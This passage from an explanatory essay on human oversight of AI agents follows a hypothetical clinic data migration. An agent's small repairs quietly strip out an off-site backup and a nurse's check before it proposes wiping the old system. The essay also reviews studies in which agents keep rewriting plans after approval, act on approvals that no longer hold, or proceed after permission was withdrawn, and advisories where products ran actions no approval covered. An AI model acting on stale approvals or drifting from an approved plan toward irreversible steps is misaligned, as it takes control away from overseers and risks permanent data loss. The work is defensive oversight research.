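Tewari proved the main results and tested them with a separate program, which found no violations in 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but Tewari did not fit the numbers to any real agent. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possibly holding investments whose value the subject could affect.

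### Agents that keep rewriting

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much freedom to revise helps a working agent. The agents wrote short programs to carry out tasks such as sorting files. While a program ran, a reviewing model could let it continue, change the data in its next step, or replace all its remaining steps.

On 20 file tasks, the original programs succeeded 13 times. When a reviewer that reasoned at length could replace the rest of the program, 15 or 16 tasks succeeded, compared with 10 to 13 for a faster reviewer. On simulated household tasks, successes rose from 85 to 87 out of 87 in one set and fell from 134 to 127 out of 134 in another. On 585 tasks involving everyday apps, agents that could rewrite their programs succeeded two more times, but they were also allowed extra requests.

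Some replacements fixed real faults. One program read student records one at a time and would have reached its limit of 100 calls. A replacement that read them in batches finished in 94 calls.

Other programs could have reached the goal, but the agent replaced them before they finished. In two failed runs of a task that sorted files by date, the agent replaced its program 71 and 62 times. Ning and colleagues replayed each replacement without letting the agent replace it again, and 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 reached the goal. In a related run, the agent made 35 replacements before it used up its calls. When they kept the first replacement and let the agent plan normally afterwards, it completed the task in 77 calls.

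Protecting a new repair from further changes for a while did not help overall. Allowing only the first revision produced no gains and three losses in 23 runs. Protecting each revision for five calls cut the amount of text the models wrote by 19 per cent, but it also produced no gains and lost one task out of 20. Sometimes a later revision completed an unfinished repair.

No person had approved any of these programs, and the study measured whether tasks succeeded. There is a separate reason to hold back from rewriting an approved plan. If a manager spends ten minutes reading a plan and the agent rewrites it ten minutes later, the manager hasn't approved the plan the agent is now following. The agent can keep revising, but every revision after approval should count against the limits.

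An agent can also return to a saved state and try again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The annotations are one model's judgement, but the distinction matters for the clinic's agent, because restarting it from Saturday night would also bring back the two-year backup.

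### Do reviewers miss gradual change?

A manager who has accepted five small changes may find it easier to accept a sixth. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, seemed to show this in the laboratory. They asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars that each held about $10 in pennies. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. They earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved, but there was a one-in-ten chance that it would be checked, and they faced a $5 penalty if it was too far off.

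Half the participants saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11, while the other half saw estimates that stayed near $10 and then jumped to $14. Both groups saw the same estimates from round 11 to round 16. The group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, and the other group approved 24 per cent. In a second study, of 74 people, the gradual-rise group approved 43 per cent of the estimates in the first two rounds at $14, and the other group approved 12 per cent.

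These results should no longer be used as evidence. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original result. His statement is on Many Co-Authors' page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, which covers where the paper's data came from. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the page, Gino helped collect the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

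People may still get used to small changes, but this paper cannot support that idea. The case for showing the manager the original plan doesn't depend on it, because even a fully alert manager who sees only the latest change cannot tell that the plan no longer includes the nurse and the off-site backup.

### What the manager should see

Before the wipe, the clinic's software could show the manager this comparison:

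| Approved | Current or proposed | Reason for the change | What the clinic loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full off-site backup | Last two years, on a disk at the clinic | Connection down, then disk too small | Protection from fire or theft, and any backup of older records |
| Load all records into the test copy | Load a sample | Test copy out of space | A full rehearsal |
| Nurse checks 200 records | Script checks the same 200 | Nurse ill | A person who might notice misplaced information |
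| Keep the old system for 30 days | Wipe it after loading (proposed) | Server cannot run both | The way back if an error appears later |

The table shows the current plan beside the baseline, with the reason for each difference. It leaves out the full local backup that the agent planned and then replaced, so the manager should also be able to open the list of all the repairs in order.

The most useful line on the screen would probably describe the combined effect of the repairs: "After this step, records more than two years old will exist only in the new system." Two changes together cause this, and a manager could read all four reasons without realizing it. Software can produce this warning if somebody has marked the backup and the old system as safeguards for the same records. Otherwise, somebody has to ask the agent directly what can no longer be undone after the next step.

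The manager also needs to know what is still possible. The two-year backup has already run, but if the off-site connection is working again, the agent can make a full backup before it wipes anything. The manager couldn't choose that with only an Approve button, so the screen could offer three answers: accept the plan, accept it once the agent has restored certain actions, or return to the old system.

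Ordinary software should fill in the first two columns from its stored plans, because agents' reports tend to resemble the plan they departed from. The reasons have to come from the agent, so each should link to evidence in the log, such as the installer's message about the server.

Comparing two lists will miss decisions that leave both lists unchanged. If the agent picked the 200 easiest records for the sample, the line would still read "200 records". Another model could search the log for such choices, but current models are not reliable at it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models records of real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user's feedback, and asked them to find the decisions the user ought to check. In one example, an agent's clean-up would have deleted data the user wanted to keep.

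Grouping the evidence by task, with links back to the source, raised the score for identifying these decisions in seven of the eight models. The best score was still only 0.52 out of 1. A manager could use such a search to find extra questions to ask, but an empty result would not mean there were no such decisions.

### Approvals that outlive what they approved

Suppose that on Saturday the manager lets the agent wipe the old system if space runs short, because a full backup is stored off-site. The agent later replaces that backup with a smaller one. The permission is still on file and still covers the wipe, but the manager's reason for giving it no longer holds.

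*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all about faults the makers have since fixed. In five cases, an approval stayed in force even though something had changed since it was given. For example, a product would run a script the user had approved even after someone had rewritten it. In another case, a queued action ran even though the policy had since become stricter.

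In the other 12 cases nothing had changed, and the product did something the approval had never covered. One product showed a command but hid some of its arguments. Another ran an approved command in a different directory. The advisories met strict selection rules, so the counts don't measure how common either fault is.

Santos-Grueiro proposes tying each approval to one exact action and the facts the approval relied on. The software that carries out the action checks both in the same indivisible step as the action, so nothing can change in between. For a script, the approval can include a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which no longer matches if anyone edits the file. An approval can also expire or work only once.

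The permissions and confirmations an agent relies on must all belong to the same approval. An agent might have valid permission to wipe the old system under one version of the plan, and confirmation that the backup is up to date under another. Both are genuine, but the manager never approved wiping the system on the strength of that backup.

Telling an agent to respect its approvals is not enough. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then altered the approval or one of the conditions partway through. The table shows how often two of the models went ahead anyway, in 36 runs of each kind.

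| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 25 | 30 |
| A notice of the change | 1 | 0 |
| A tool for checking the current status | 2 | 22 |

Some of the unannounced changes were impossible to discover, so the first row partly reflects the set-up. In the last row, which is more revealing, GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after the change in 34 of its 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. When the service itself checked the approval, it refused every unauthorised change, as it was designed to.

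A refusal doesn't have to end the work. In a set of coding tasks, the researcher withdrew the agent's permission to publish to the live site but didn't tell the agent. The service rejected the request to publish, and in 11 of 12 runs the three strongest models published to a test site instead. They had separate permission to do that, and their instructions named it as the fallback. The clinic's retreat could work the same way.

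*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a delegated agent can continue after the parent agent has changed its plan. If the delegated agent is already preparing to wipe the old system when the manager says no, the software has to cancel that agent's permission as well.

### Asking again about only part of the plan

An approval tied to exact conditions will lapse often, and the manager will not want to reread ten lines each time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, propose asking again only about the parts that a change affects. Their software records which permissions depend on which facts. If one of two passengers changes a travel date, the approval for that passenger's flight lapses, but the other passenger's booking stands. If the new flight costs $120 and the user's limit was $100, the software asks the user to raise the limit for that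 passenger only.

In tests with three models on airline and shopping tasks, this made the agents' actions safer and let them complete a larger share of tasks. At the clinic, a smaller backup would cancel the permission to wipe the old system but would not affect the export and conversion.

The method works only if someone has recorded that the wipe depends on the backup. A manager who answers six narrow questions may also never look at the whole plan. An answer to one of these questions should therefore let the agent take the step it covers, but only a decision on the whole plan should reset the baseline.

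### How often to ask

Frequent approval requests are already normal. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 15 of 21 agent products surveyed in April 2026 asked people to approve individual actions as the agent worked. A single programming task could produce dozens of requests, and according to the paper, users under this pressure turn into "OK-button machines".

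More requests give the manager more chances to catch a mistake, but they help less if the manager approves them out of habit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful review of the whole plan has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a bad one, and a hurried look at one change has a 20 per cent chance. If six hurried looks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74 per cent. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a manager who approves the first five out of habit will probably approve the sixth too. In the extreme case, six looks have the same 20 per cent chance as one. The clinic's worst loss also came from a combination of repairs, which a request about one repair would not show.

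This favours fewer requests that each cover more, as long as they come early enough. With a baseline limit of 6, the clinic's manager would get one request, just before the agent committed to the wipe. Marking four lines as safeguards would produce five requests, almost as many as asking about every change, because only the change to the test copy leaves all four lines alone.

The manager could reduce the number of calls by approving some substitutes at the start. For instance, the manager could allow the agent to use an encrypted disk if the off-site store is unavailable, as long as the disk holds every record. The first repair would then go ahead without a call, and the second would need one because the disk was too small. Approving the substitutes takes a few minutes on Friday, when the manager has time to think.

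"Always allow" is a much riskier way to save time. The survey found that such permissions widen what an agent may do and that no product had a principled way to narrow it again. A manager who chose it when the nurse called in sick could be letting the agent replace any check, on that weekend and on later ones. If the software offers the option at all, the permission should be limited to one named check and expire when bookings reopen.

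The manager may also not answer. Silence should never count as approval, and waiting is safe only while the clinic can still open on Monday. Each request should state a deadline and what the agent will do if no answer arrives by then. Before the wipe, the agent can return to the old system, which loses a weekend's work but none of the clinic's records.
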